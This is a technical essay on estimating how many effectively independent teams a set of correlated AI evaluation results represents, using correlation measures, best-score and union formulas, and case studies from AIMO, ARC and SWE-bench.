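The 1.7 applies instead to how precisely the results measure the average success rate on a larger pool of tasks from which these were drawn. Each task is one draw from that pool, and having more teams attempt it can't make it more representative. With 50 tasks, the 600 results are equivalent to about 84 independent ones. If the teams solve about half the tasks and are equally strong overall, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points, compared with 4 if all 600 results were independent. Doubling the number of tasks would double the 84, while doubling the number of teams, with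 the same average correlation, would raise it only to 86.

Bay and Yearick found the same contrast in records of Llama 3 models answering each mathematics problem 10,000 times. The attempts at any one problem were independent, so they measured a model's success rate on that problem very precisely. But because the problems differed widely in difficulty, each problem's 10,000 attempts gave only about as much information about the benchmark average as two independent results.

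| Question | Correlation to use | 12-team example |
|---|---|---|
| How precisely do the results measure the average success rate of teams on these particular tasks? | Conditional, with groups | 3.8 with equal weights, 5.3 with the best weights |
| How precisely do they measure the average success rate on a larger pool of similar tasks? | Raw, averaged over all pairs | 1.7 |

To estimate how far shared methods reduced the number of separate attempts, an evaluator needs the conditional correlation. Using the 1.7 would wrongly attribute the effect of the benchmark's range of difficulty to the teams.

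### When correlations don't fit into groups

Sometimes the correlations are too uneven to describe by group, for example when a team shares a scaffold with one rival and a prompt recipe with another. The evaluator can then use the full correlation matrix, which has one row and one column for each of the *k* teams. Its *k* eigenvalues add up to *k*, and each measures how much of the variation in results follows one of *k* separate patterns. The eigenvalues are all 1 if the teams are uncorrelated, while one is *k* and the rest are 0 if the teams are perfectly correlated.

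Analysts use two measures based on these eigenvalues:

k / λ_max

(Σλ)² / Σλ²

The first divides the number of teams by the largest eigenvalue. The second is the participation ratio, which equals k² divided by the sum of the squared correlations in the matrix, including the 1s on the diagonal.

The participation ratio comes from weather research. Bretherton, Widmann and colleagues (1999), in *The Effective Number of Spatial Degrees of Freedom of a Time-Varying Field*, credit it to work by Bagrov and TerMegreditchian in 1969. It is the number of independent, equally variable weather stations whose summed squared departures from normal would fluctuate as much as the total across the real stations does. For winter maps of atmospheric pressure patterns with 672 grid points, that number was about 19. Kohli cites the 1999 paper when introducing the largest-eigenvalue measure, but the paper is about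 the participation ratio and a related estimate.

If all pairs have the same correlation ρ, the largest eigenvalue is 1 + (k − 1)ρ, so the first measure equals Kish's formula. The participation ratio becomes k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ²], which is higher than the Kish count when ρ is between 0 and 1, because squaring ρ makes it smaller. Yu and colleagues warn against treating the two as the same.

In Kohli's panel of nine AI judges, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. Kish's formula gives 2.18 effective judges, and the largest-eigenvalue measure gives 2.16. Kohli doesn't report the participation ratio, but the published average and spread of the correlations imply about 3.9, which a reader could easily mistake for evidence of a much more diverse panel.

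The measures differ even more for the 12 teams.

| Measure | Conditional correlations | Raw correlations |
|---|---|---|
| k divided by the largest eigenvalue | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| Kish's formula, equal weights | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| Best possible weights | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| Participation ratio | 6.1 | 2.6 |

The largest-eigenvalue measure is never larger than the result of Kish's formula with equal weights. The two are close when a single factor correlates all the teams, as difficulty does in the raw correlations. They differ more when the teams form unconnected groups, because the largest eigenvalue then reflects only the biggest group. If the other four teams had all belonged to a single group, the eigenvalue measure would still have been 2.9, while Kish's formula would have given 3.4 instead of 3.8.

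The participation ratio of 6.1 is higher than the effective number of teams that any weighted average of these teams can achieve, so it overstates the precision of an average. It is suited to questions about variability. Bretherton and colleagues describe the same distinction for measurements over time. If each of 100 readings correlates at 0.5 with the one before, and the correlation halves with each further step, the readings count as about 33 independent readings for estimating a mean, but 60 for questions about variance or correlation.

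The two agree in some cases. Del Giudice (2020) explains in *Effective Dimensionality* that if variables form *n* equal clusters, with perfect correlation within each and none between them, an eigenvalue-based count gives *n*. Twelve teams in four such clusters of three count as four by every measure in the table.

The measures disagree most when correlations are negative. Two teams using the previous section's methods A and B, which do well on opposite halves of the tasks, would correlate at about −0.38. Kish's formula gives 3.2 effective teams because their errors partly cancel in an average. The participation ratio gives 1.8 because it squares the correlation, which removes the minus sign and makes complementary teams look redundant.

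The participation ratio also comes out too low when there are few tasks, because it uses squared correlations. Chance correlations between unrelated teams cancel when averaged, but their squares add up. According to Bretherton and colleagues, the estimate is roughly the true value divided by one plus the ratio of that value to the number of independent observations. Twelve unrelated teams tested on 20 tasks would therefore give an estimate of about 7.5. The formula assumes normally distributed data, so it is only a rough guide for a solve table. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* reports the same problem in measurements of neural networks and proposes a corrected estimator.

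Kish's formula with the average correlation is enough for calculating the precision of an average, however uneven the correlations are. The largest-eigenvalue measure is a useful check. If it gives a much lower effective number of teams than Kish's formula, one cluster of teams probably dominates, and the evaluator should look at the groups again.

Pennell and Reichler used the participation ratio for their 24 climate models and got about 7.5 after removing the common error pattern. A second method gave about 9. With the common pattern left in, the participation ratio was only three to four. The result depended heavily on whether they counted the errors common to all the models, just as the result from a solve table depends on whether we count the difficulty common to all teams.

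### Carrying the uncertainty through

The effective number of teams falls as the correlation rises, so the evaluator can convert each end of the interval for ρ directly. For the eight-team table, the interval for ρ was 0.46 to 0.70, which converts to 1.4 to 1.9 effective teams. For the 12 teams, suppose the conditional correlation of 0.45 has an interval of 0.25 to 0.65.

| Conditional correlation | Equal weights | Best weights |
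|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5.4 | 6.5 |
| 0.45 | 3.8 | 5.3 |
| 0.65 | 2.9 | 4.7 |

With equal weights, the estimate is 3.8 effective teams, with an interval from 2.9 to 5.4. The interval extends further above the estimate than below it, so a symmetric margin of error would misstate both ends. If the interval for ρ reaches zero, the upper end of the interval for the effective number reaches 12, and the results are compatible with complete independence.

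Kohli instead recalculated the effective number in each of 10,000 resamples of the 1,000 test items and got an interval of 2.07 to 2.31. The interval is narrow because there were so many items, and it applies only to those nine judges.

The choice of groups can matter as much as the sampling error. If a broader grouping rule merged the pair with the group of eight, the 12 teams would form groups of 10, 1 and 1. With ρ still at 0.45, the effective number would fall from 3.8 to 2.7 with equal weights, and from 5.3 to 4.0 with the best weights. An evaluator who drew up both a narrow and a broad grouping should calculate the effective number for each.

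On nearly solved benchmarks, the effective number is as unstable as phi. Two agents that each solve 19 of 20 challenges count as 1 team if they miss the same challenge and as 2.1 if they miss different ones. Bay and Yearick recommend treating negative estimates of phi from such benchmarks as zero, which would only lower the 2.1 to 2.

### What one more team adds

Adding a team to a group of *m* raises that group's worth, under the best weights, by

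(1 − ρ) / {[1 + (m − 1)ρ] × [1 + mρ]}

Both factors in the denominator grow with *m*, so in large groups the gain from adding a team is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the group's size. The table shows how much a thirteenth team would change the effective number in the example.

| The new team joins | Change with equal weights | Change with the best weights |
|---|---|---|
| The group of eight | −0.13 | +0.03 |
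| The group of two | +0.35 | +0.20 |
| A team that was on its own | +0.45 | +0.38 |
| No existing group | +0.54 | +1.00 |

Adding a ninth team to the largest group makes a plain average less precise, because that group already has too much weight. With the best weights, the ninth team adds 0.03 effective teams. Even an unlimited number of further teams in that group would add only 0.29 in total, less than a third of what one unrelated team adds. An organiser with money for one more team should therefore look for one from a new lineage, even if it costs several times as much.

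In forecasting research, Clemen and Winkler similarly found that adding an expert who is correlated with the existing ones usually contributes very little, a result that Morrison and Schmittlein (1991) call surprising in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* In Kohli's panel, five of the nine judges were worth 1.96 independent ones on average, and the remaining four added only 0.22. Pennell and Reichler estimated that a twenty-fifth climate model would add 1 to 1.5 percent to the information in their collection, compared with about 4 percent if the models had been independent.

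A team from a new lineage adds the full 1.00 to the effective number of teams only if it has nothing in common with the others beyond the difficulty of the tasks. If teams in different groups still had a conditional correlation of 0.10, the new team would add 0.40, and a ninth team in the largest group would add 0.02.

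## The effective number for the best score and for tasks solved by anyone

Evaluators usually judge elicitation by the best team's score or by the set of tasks that at least one team solved. Kish's formula is meant for averages, and applying it to a best score makes a group of similar teams look much less useful than it was.

### The best of several correlated scores

Suppose the total scores of *k* teams follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and any two teams' scores have correlation ρ. Each score then has a part that all the teams share and a part of its own:

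score of team i = μ + σ√ρ × Z₀ + σ√(1 − ρ) × Zᵢ

Z₀ and the Zᵢ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The shared part, Z₀, raises or lowers every score by the same amount, so it has no effect on which team comes first, and over many repetitions it averages zero. That leaves

E[best score] = μ + σ√(1 − ρ) × m_k

where m_k is the expected largest of *k* independent standard normal draws. The best of the correlated teams therefore lies, on average, √(1 − ρ) times as far above the mean as the best of *k* independent teams.

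For ten teams, m_k is 1.54. If their average score is 60 points with a standard deviation of 10, the best of ten independent teams will score about 75.4, while the best of ten teams with ρ = 0.5 will score about 70.9. The best of four independent teams would score 70.3 and the best of five 71.6, so the ten correlated teams match about 4.4 independent ones.

| Correlation of total scores | Expected best of ten teams | Effective number for the best score | Kish's formula |
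|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 74.6 | 8.6 | 5.3 |
| 0.26 | 73.2 | 6.7 | 3.0 |
| 0.50 | 70.9 | 4.4 | 1.8 |
| 0.80 | 66.9 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

As teams are added, Kish's effective number levels off at 1/ρ, but the effective number for the best score grows without limit. With ρ = 0.5, a hundred teams are equivalent to about 16 independent teams for the best score and 2.0 for the average.

The factor √(1 − ρ) also appears in a bound that doesn't assume normal scores. For two scores with equal means and standard deviations, a result in *Maximizing the expected range from dependent observations under mean-variance information* (2014) implies that the expected best score exceeds the mean by at most σ√((1 − ρ)/2). With normal scores, the expected excess is about 80 percent of that limit.

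The effective number is lower than 4.4 if the evaluator's main worry is that every team did badly. With ρ = 0.5, all ten teams score below μ exactly when −Z₀ is larger than every Zᵢ. These eleven values are independent draws from the same distribution, so −Z₀ is the largest one time in eleven. Ten independent teams would all score below μ only about one time in a thousand. For this question, the ten correlated teams are equivalent to about 3.5 independent teams.

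A team's strength matters more for a best score than for an average. Suppose the first team has an expected score of 60 and a standard deviation of 10. Adding an equally strong team whose score has a correlation of 0.5 with the first raises the expected best score by about 4.0 points. Adding an independent team that is 10 points weaker raises it by only 2.0. An organiser who wants a high best score may therefore do better to add a strong team similar to an existing one than a weaker independent team, even though the independent team would add more to the effective number for an average.

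Rerunning a system raises the best score too. *Model Capability Dominates* reports 21 runs of one unchanged system on the 50 problems of the third AI Mathematical Olympiad. The scores averaged 39.3 with a standard deviation of 1.7. The formula for independent scores therefore predicts a best of about 42.5, and the actual best was 42. A variant that told the model to start by writing code scored 41 on its first run, which looked like an improvement, but it scored 38 and 34 on the next two. A best score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many runs it came from.

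### Why one round of scores can't reveal the correlation

The ρ in these formulas is the correlation between teams' total scores over imagined repetitions of the whole exercise. The task-level correlation in a solve table is easily confused with ρ but does not determine it. The table below shows three possible histories for Teams A and B, the invented pair from the first section, with 100 tasks.

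| How the results came about | Expected phi in one solve table | Correlation of total scores |
|---|---|---|
| Half the tasks are easy and half hard; the teams work separately on the same tasks every time | 0.67 | 0 |
| All tasks are equally hard; B takes A's result on two thirds of them | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| All tasks are equally hard; the teams work separately, but the organiser's time limit gives both a success rate of 50 percent in some repetitions and 70 percent in others | 0 | 0.81 |

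In the first row, difficulty leads the teams to solve the same tasks, but A's luck on a given day is independent of B's. For the third row, we assume that the two time limits are equally common. Within a single repetition, the teams' results look unrelated, but their totals rise and fall together across repetitions.

The answer also depends on what counts as a repetition. If each repetition in the first row used new tasks from the same pool, the correlation of total scores would rise from 0 to 0.67, because a set with many easy tasks would raise both teams' scores.

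One round yields one total per team, which is too little to estimate ρ. The teams' deviations from the round's average always sum to zero, so multiplying the deviations for every pair of teams, averaging the products and dividing by the variance gives −1/(k − 1) for any scores that aren't all equal. With ten teams, the estimated correlation is always −0.11.

*Model Capability Dominates* makes this mistake with repeated attempts at a single problem instead of with teams. Its formula uses each problem's own success rate as the average, so the result depends only on the number of attempts. The paper reports −0.143 for eight attempts and −0.5 for three, as the algebra requires. All 19 of its estimates are negative, and it concludes that the attempts had no correlation left for more varied prompts to remove, but the formula would have given the same estimates for any data.

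The spread of the teams' scores in one round estimates σ√(1 − ρ), the product in the formula for the best score, but not σ and ρ separately. An evaluator who uses this observed spread to predict a best score has already allowed for the correlation and shouldn't multiply by √(1 − ρ) again.

To estimate ρ, the evaluator would need the same teams to repeat the exercise several times, starting from scratch each time. Few organisers could pay for that. More realistically, the evaluator can calculate the effective number for several assumed values of ρ, as in the table for ten teams, and state that these values are assumptions.

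### Counting the tasks that any team solved

The union doesn't need an imagined distribution of total scores, because the evaluator can count it in the solve table. Its effective number is the number of independent teams, each with the observed average success rate, that would solve as many tasks between them on average. If all tasks are equally hard, *n* independent teams with success rate *p* solve a share C = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ of them, which gives

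n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

In the eight-team table, 38 of the 50 tasks were solved by at least one team, so *C* is 0.76. With *p* at 0.52, the eight teams count as 1.9 independent teams.

That figure assumes that every shared failure is a sign of redundancy. If differences in task difficulty cause some of those failures, it takes more independent teams to reach 38. The table below shows the effective number under the beta-binomial model for different amounts of correlation that difficulty alone might produce.

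| Correlation due to difficulty | Tasks that eight independent teams would solve | Effective number for the union |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.9 | 1.9 |
| 0.42 | 43.0 | 3.5 |
| 0.58 | 38.7 | 6.7 |

The middle row uses the correlation for teams in different groups, taken from the earlier hypothetical example with two lineage groups. In the bottom row, difficulty accounts for the whole raw correlation. The effective number is still below eight there, but only because the teams solved 38 tasks and the model predicts 38.7, a difference that could easily be chance.

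Eight teams can therefore count as anything from about two to about seven, depending on an assumption we can't test from the union. The range widens if some tasks are impossible for every team. If all 12 unsolved tasks are impossible, the teams solved everything they could have, and the union puts no upper limit on their effective number.

Repeat runs of one model show how misleading the equal-difficulty formula can be. *Model Capability Dominates* cites an analysis by the Olympiad's hosts, who ran the open model gpt-oss-120b many times on the third contest's 50 private problems. On average, 20 attempts included a correct answer to about 45.5 of the problems, and 100 attempts to about 49. The paper puts the model's success rate on individual attempts at about 69 percent. If that rate holds for these problems, the formula gives an effective number of 2.1 for 20 attempts and 3.3 for 100. But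 repeat attempts at any one problem are independent, so these numbers are low entirely because the problems differ in difficulty.

The same figures show that the set of tasks solved by anyone can grow without any new team. A fair test of what the other teams contributed compares the tasks solved by all the teams together with those solved in the same number of runs by the strongest team. If eight teams together solve 38 tasks and eight runs by the strongest team solve 37, the other seven teams have added very little.

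The solve table gives a quick estimate of what another team would add. Four tasks in the eight-team table have only one solver each, so removing a team at random would lose half a task (4/8) on average. A ninth team of the same general kind would add about as much. A team with a new method might add much more, but the table has no information about such teams.

A union also requires someone who can recognise a correct answer, and majority voting often fails to select it. On the 50 problems of the third Olympiad, the best voting run scored 42, while 20 attempts included a correct answer for 45.5 problems. *Model Capability Dominates* attributes the gap to wrong answers that got more votes than the correct ones. Its negative results on prompts are therefore limited evidence about the union. Eight attempts split equally between four prompts scored 38, slightly below the usual 39.3, but a prompt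 that solves a few unusual problems would often lose the vote and still enlarge the union.

*How to Host a Data Competition* (2019), which analyses a contest in detecting and identifying radiation sources, suggests combining teams that are good at different parts of the problem into one "super-solution". It also suggests comparing rankings across types of task to see whether teams differ in method. If they all use basically the same approach, the ranking should stay the same for each type of task, with the best team slightly ahead on all of them. A low-ranked team that beats the leaders on one type of task probably uses a different method and is a good candidate to add to the union.

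### AIMO Progress Prize 2

The second AI Mathematical Olympiad, or AIMO Progress Prize 2, is a real case in which the leading teams overlapped heavily. The five prize-winning teams solved 33, 34, 28, 25 and 25 of the 50 problems in the public set, and together they solved 38. If all the problems had been equally hard and the teams independent, the chance that all five failed a given problem would have been

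0.34 × 0.32 × 0.44 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.012

or 0.6 problems out of 50. They would have solved about 49. By the equal-difficulty formula, the five teams count as 1.6. Put more simply, the strongest team missed 16 problems, and the other four solved only four of those.

Some of this overlap must come from difficulty, but the teams also had much in common. According to *AIMO-2 Winning Solution*, the winning team, NVIDIA's NemoSkills, started from Qwen2.5-14B-Base, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The team trained it on worked solutions from two larger reasoning models, and 2.7 million of the 3.2 million text solutions the team kept came from one of them, DeepSeek-R1. *Towards a More Efficient Reasoning LLM* (Yoshihara, 2025) reports that the second-placed team started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, also a Qwen2.5 model, which DeepSeek had already trained on R1's output. Yoshihara's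 own team, which came ninth, used the same model.

The first two teams would therefore belong to one lineage group for the broad question of what AI can do. The other three winners probably started from R1's descendants as well. Yoshihara gives rough public scores for open models that nobody had adapted to the contest. Older mathematics models solved 2 to 8 problems, Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview about 18, and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B about 27. A team that scored 25 or 28 would have had to improve greatly on anything outside the R1 family. A public notebook that ran the smaller 7B version scored 27, two more than two of the prize-winners. (The final ranking depended on a separate private set.)

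The contest also limited every system to five hours on four modest graphics chips, which in practice held each attempt to between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Yoshihara shows that accuracy on a similar exam is much lower at the bottom of that range than at the top. *Model Capability Dominates* reports that commercial models with enough computing power solved 50 out of 50 problems from the contest in March 2025. AI at the time could therefore probably have solved the 12 problems that all five winners missed.

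NVIDIA's *Math Test?* reports that over 2,200 teams took part. Together they solved 47 of the public problems, nine more than the five winners. Some of these extra solves may be lucky guesses, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that the wider field had abilities the winners lacked. Every answer was a whole number from 0 to 999, and the contest didn't check the reasoning. If 2,000 teams each guessed at random on a problem that none of them understood, at least one would be right about 86 percent of the time. On the 12 problems that the winners missed, this guessing alone would produce about ten "solved" problems.

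Models don't guess evenly, and many will have given the same popular wrong answers, so the real number of lucky solves is probably lower. But teams could submit once a day, so they had more than one chance. To separate ability from luck, the evaluator needs to know how many teams solved each problem. Random guesses by 2,000 teams would produce about two correct answers per problem. A problem with hundreds of correct answers is therefore safe to count, while one with two or three needs a repeat run or a look at the reasoning.

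### The 2020 ARC contest

In an earlier Kaggle contest, the teams together solved far more tasks than the best team solved alone. The 2020 contest attracted 914 teams and used 100 hidden tasks from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. In each ARC task, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The best entry solved 20 percent of the tasks, but *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) reports that 49 percent were solved by at least one team.

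We can compare the two contests by estimating how many independent teams, each as strong as the best entry, would together solve as many tasks as the whole field did if all tasks were equally hard. Average success rates would be a better basis than the best entry's score, but they are not available for the full fields.

| Contest | Best entry | Union | Independent teams as strong as the best |
|---|---|---|---|
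| ARC 2020, all teams | 20 of 100 | 49 | 3.0 |
| AIMO 2, five winners | 34 of 50 | 38 | 1.3 |
| AIMO 2, all teams | 34 of 50 | 47 | 2.5 |

The contests differ less on this scale than in their raw scores. A best score of 20 percent leaves other teams much more room to add solved tasks than a best score of 68 percent does. Three independent teams that each score 20 percent would solve 49 percent of tasks between them. The comparison between all ARC teams and the five AIMO winners is also unequal, because the ARC union pools 914 teams.

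Still, the ARC teams seem to have varied more, even though the successful ones all used some version of brute-force search. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) explains that the first- and second-placed programs both tried sequences of grid operations until one turned the example inputs into the correct outputs. People had chosen those operations by hand, and a program without one for, say, completing a symmetrical pattern would fail any task that needed it, however long it searched. A rival program that included the operation could succeed. The winner's list had 142 operations, and other participants wrote their own lists. The AIMO teams who started from Qwen2.5 and R1 inherited most of their mathematical knowledge from the same source, so they were more likely to have the same gaps.

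The ARC results therefore support not putting teams in the same lineage group merely because they share a technique. Nearly all the successful entries used brute-force search, so grouping by technique would have put them together even though they solved very different tasks.

Repeated feedback might explain much of the ARC union, but guessing can't, because an answer counts only if every cell of the output grid is correct. Basaldúa (2020), a participant's account in *Formal Fields*, notes that teams could submit three times a day for three months, so that by the end the tasks "were not really unseen". Teams could also merge and pool whatever had worked. Basaldúa describes every submission except the winner's as a collection of solutions that participants had found by trial and error. Weights & Biases' *Thoughts on the ARC benchmark* criticises the contest for having no separate private leaderboard,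 so the tasks that gave feedback also decided the result. A team could keep an operation just because it had raised the score. The 49 percent therefore covers an unknown number of attempts, some fitted to these tasks, rather than one try by each of 914 teams.

Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, see the union as a sign of a problem with the benchmark. They argue that if brute-force search could solve nearly half the tasks, those tasks revealed little about abstract reasoning, and they designed the next version to resist such search. For an evaluator who wants to know what AI can do by any method, however, the union of 49 percent was a better guide than the winner's 20 percent. The best single-system scores stayed around 34 percent until early 2024, and no single system passed the 2020 union until that year's contest, when one scored 55.5 percent.

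By then, the entries together had again solved more tasks than any single entry. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that a large ensemble of Kaggle solutions could score 81 percent on the private tasks. About two independent systems as strong as the best one would together reach that score, although all the top teams in 2024 used the same broad technique, adapting their systems to each task during the test.

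## How far shared scaffolds, prompts and models align results in published data

An evaluator who is still planning an exercise, or who has only the teams' total scores, can't calculate a correlation. Published results can supply a starting value, but most are raw correlations, and few studies changed one component while holding the others fixed. Several of the studies below published counts or variance shares instead of correlations, so we calculate correlations from those.

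### The top of the SWE-bench leaderboard

Liu and colleagues compared the results of the 134 entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard bug by bug. The ten best entries solved 77.3 percent of the 500 bugs on average. All ten solved the same 285 bugs and failed the same 51, so their results differed on only 164. If the ten had been independent, with the same average solve rate, and the bugs had all been equally hard, all ten would have solved about 38 of the same bugs, and almost certainly no bug would have gone unsolved.

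Liu and colleagues call 164 the "effective size" of the comparison and write it as n_eff. The previous sections used this symbol for an effective number of teams, but here it counts tasks that separate the ten systems. It doesn't measure how many independent entries the ten are equivalent to.

Their measure of overlap is nesting, the share of the weaker system's solved bugs that the stronger system also solved. Among the 16 entries that solved at least 370 bugs, the median was 0.935, compared with 0.774 if the overlap were random. When two systems solve the same share *p* of the tasks, nesting converts directly to a phi coefficient:

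φ = (nesting − p) / (1 − p)

With *p* at 0.774, phi is about 0.71. The two leading entries each solved 396 bugs, 378 of them in common, which gives a phi of 0.78. A beta-binomial model with a correlation of 0.7 predicts that about 50 bugs would be failed by all of the top ten entries and about 307 would be solved by all ten. The actual counts are fairly close, at 51 and 285.

Liu and colleagues found that nesting exceeded the random level by the most in the weakest group of entries, which solved 100 to 199 bugs each. This is partly because weak entries have more room to exceed that level. But when the overlap is converted to phi, it is at most 0.54 in that group, so strong entries resemble one another more than weak ones do.

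Together, the top ten entries solved 449 bugs, against 396 for the best entry alone. Liu and colleagues consider this gain small, which is fair if the aim is to build a better product by combining systems. It looks more important for elicitation, because the other nine entries solved 53 of the 104 bugs that the best one missed. A second run of the best entry might also have solved some of those 53, but we can't tell from the leaderboard how many.

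The 0.71 is a raw correlation, and it's unclear how much sharing contributed to it because the leaderboard's records often don't identify the model or the scaffold. Task difficulty clearly contributes. Before any of these agents existed, human annotators estimated that 49 percent of the 285 bugs all ten systems solved would take under 15 minutes to fix, compared with 14 percent of the 51 bugs none of them solved. All ten systems therefore failed to fix about seven bugs that looked easy to people.

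Such bugs may point to a shared weakness, but the task may also be broken. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes repairs to a related benchmark in which many hidden tests checked for things the instructions never mentioned. One test required an application to appear as "Sample", but the instructions led agents to write "Sample.app". Before the repairs, every configuration tested had failed 18 of the 27 tasks whose instructions were repaired. The leading systems now all solve 15. In a solve table, the earlier failures would have looked like either difficulty or a shared blind spot.

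### One model under two scaffolds

*Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the best data on changing the scaffold while keeping the model the same. It analysed 147,002 recorded runs of coding agents from two public collections, including runs of the open model Qwen3.5-122B under both SWE-agent and OpenHands. The two scaffolds had 7,102 tasks in common. On an average task, SWE-agent succeeded in 47.3 percent of attempts and OpenHands in 33.2 percent. But the tasks that were easier under one scaffold were mostly easier under the other, with a rank correlation of 0.67 between the two sets of solve rates.

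That isn't yet a correlation between two teams' columns in a solve table, because a solve rate averages several runs. With these two scaffolds, there were only about two runs per task, so the rates are noisy too. Srinivasan and colleagues also report how well repeat runs of the same agent correlate: 0.77 for SWE-agent and 0.71 for OpenHands with this model. These figures let us make a rough conversion:

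1. The average of two runs has a reliability of 2r / (1 + r), where *r* is the repeat correlation. This gives 0.87 and 0.83.
2. Dividing 0.67 by √(0.87 × 0.83) gives an underlying correlation of about 0.79 between the two agents.
3. Multiplying by √(0.77 × 0.71) puts the noise of single runs back and gives about 0.58.

The result comes from treating a rank correlation as an ordinary one, so its second decimal is unreliable. It is very close to the average of 0.56 for the three SWE-bench tools that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two agents that share a model but have clearly different scaffolds seem to correlate at a little under 0.6 when they solve between a third and a half of the tasks.

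Results from two teams that ran identical systems would correlate at about 0.74, the average repeat correlation, compared with 0.58 for teams with different scaffolds. Under the within-group and cross-group formula, the conditional correlation from sharing a scaffold is (0.74 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.4. This is roughly an upper limit for these agents, because real teams that share a scaffold usually differ in their prompts or settings. It may also be somewhat too high because the two scaffolds differ in strength, which lowers the 0.58.

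The repeat correlation was 0.80 for OpenHands with Qwen3-Coder and 0.82 with MiniMax-M2.5, compared with 0.30 for the GPT-4o agent on the hardest GAIA questions. The two coding agents' results were therefore much more consistent from run to run.

### How a scaffold can explain 0.3 percent of the variance or a quarter

Published estimates of how much scaffolds matter appear to conflict. Dan and colleagues ran three open-weight models under three scaffolds on all 642 tasks of their repaired benchmark, with one counted attempt at each. Differences between tasks explained 31.7 percent of the variance in whether a run succeeded. The model explained 2.65 percent, the scaffold 0.29 percent, and the pairing of model and scaffold 0.36 percent. The remaining 65 percent was run-to-run variation on individual tasks.

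Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) found a far larger share in *MedicalHarness*, where the scaffold and its interaction with the model accounted for about a quarter of the variance. They ran five open-weight models under five scaffolds, three times each, on 107 medical tasks such as calculating risk scores and searching patient histories.

Most of the gap arises because the two studies' percentages have different denominators. Wang and colleagues averaged each agent's results over the tasks in a category, then divided up the variance of those averages. Dan and colleagues divided up the variance of single successes and failures, most of which comes from tasks and chance. Without those two parts, the remaining shares in their study add up to 3.30 percent. The scaffold and its pairing with the model account for 0.65 percentage points of that, or about a fifth, so the two studies nearly agree when compared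 on the same basis.

Neither figure measures whether agents with different scaffolds solve the same tasks. Two scaffolds with equal average scores add nothing to the scaffold's share, even if their agents solve entirely different tasks. Dan and colleagues' division puts such differences in the 65 percent, mixed with luck.

The published counts for individual pairs include differences that can't be seen in the totals. GLM-5.3 solved 614 tasks under mini-SWE-agent and 620 under a scaffold called Pi, but the outcomes differed on 36 tasks. Of the 22 tasks it failed under Pi, it solved 15 under mini-SWE-agent. The phi coefficients for all nine pairs can be calculated from these counts.

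| Model | mini-SWE-agent and Pi | mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode | Pi and OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Inkling | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.42 |

The average coefficient is 0.38, well below the 0.58 for SWE-agent and OpenHands. These agents solved between 84 and 98 percent of the tasks, so for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each coefficient is based on only 6 to 11 shared failures. With so few failures and a single attempt per task, we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from the scaffolds and how much from chance. Pi and OpenCode both give the model structured tools for reading and editing files, while mini-SWE-agent offers only a command line and stops any command after 30 seconds. Pi and OpenCode have the highest average, 0.44, but the difference is too small to support a conclusion.

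The same study allows a rough comparison with pairs of agents that use different models. The published shares are consistent with a plain division of the sum of squares. If they were calculated that way, the task's share for nine agents with an average correlation of ρ is roughly (1 + 8ρ) / 9. A share of 31.7 percent gives a ρ of about 0.23 over all 36 pairs. The nine pairs with a common model average 0.38, so the other 27 must average just under 0.2. Sharing a model therefore about doubled the correlation, and the conditional correlation due to the model is about 0.25. This estimate is a little high because Inkling was noticeably weaker than the other two models, which lowers the cross-model correlation.

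### Evidence that scaffolds change which tasks get solved

Hardy and colleagues fitted the statistical model with a task-by-scaffold term to 29,923 runs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests many models on nine agent benchmarks. They could not tell whether models or scaffolds made a bigger difference to overall success, but they estimated an 84 percent probability that scaffolds vary more than models do in which tasks they make easier or harder. This evidence is suggestive, not conclusive. It fits the counts for GLM-5.3, where changing the scaffold barely changed the score but changed the outcome on many tasks.

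Hardy and colleagues also report an "inter-scaffold reliability" for each benchmark, which measures whether two scaffolds rank the same models in the same order. It ranged from 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web, a set of tasks on live websites, to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers. Two scaffolds could have a reliability near 1 and still solve different tasks, so it isn't a correlation between teams. The estimates are imprecise because there are so few scaffolds per benchmark, and the interval for Online-Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.58.

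For an evaluator who wants to compare models on Online-Mind2Web, adding a second or third scaffold would help much more than adding tasks. Even an unlimited number of further tasks would raise the reliability of the model ranking only from 0.148 to 0.153.

Leaderboard entries suggest larger effects on total scores. Liu and colleagues found nine scaffolds paired with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with totals ranging from 168 to 317 of the 500 bugs solved. For models with at least two scaffolds, the gap between the best and worst was typically 78 bugs, compared with 27 between repeat submissions of the same pairing. The entries come from different teams and dates, so these gaps combine the effects of scaffold, effort and experience. The paper's joint estimate of scaffold and model effects explained 98.9 percent of the variance, but it estimated 16 quantities from only 20 combinations, which would give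 a good fit in almost any case.

When Dan and colleagues gave every combination of model and scaffold the same tasks and time limit, the best and worst scaffolds were 0.9 points apart for GLM-5.3 and 1.7 for Kimi K3. For Inkling, the weakest of the three models, the gap was 7.5 points. Strong models may depend less on their scaffolds, or their scores may have had little room to differ because they had nearly solved the benchmark.

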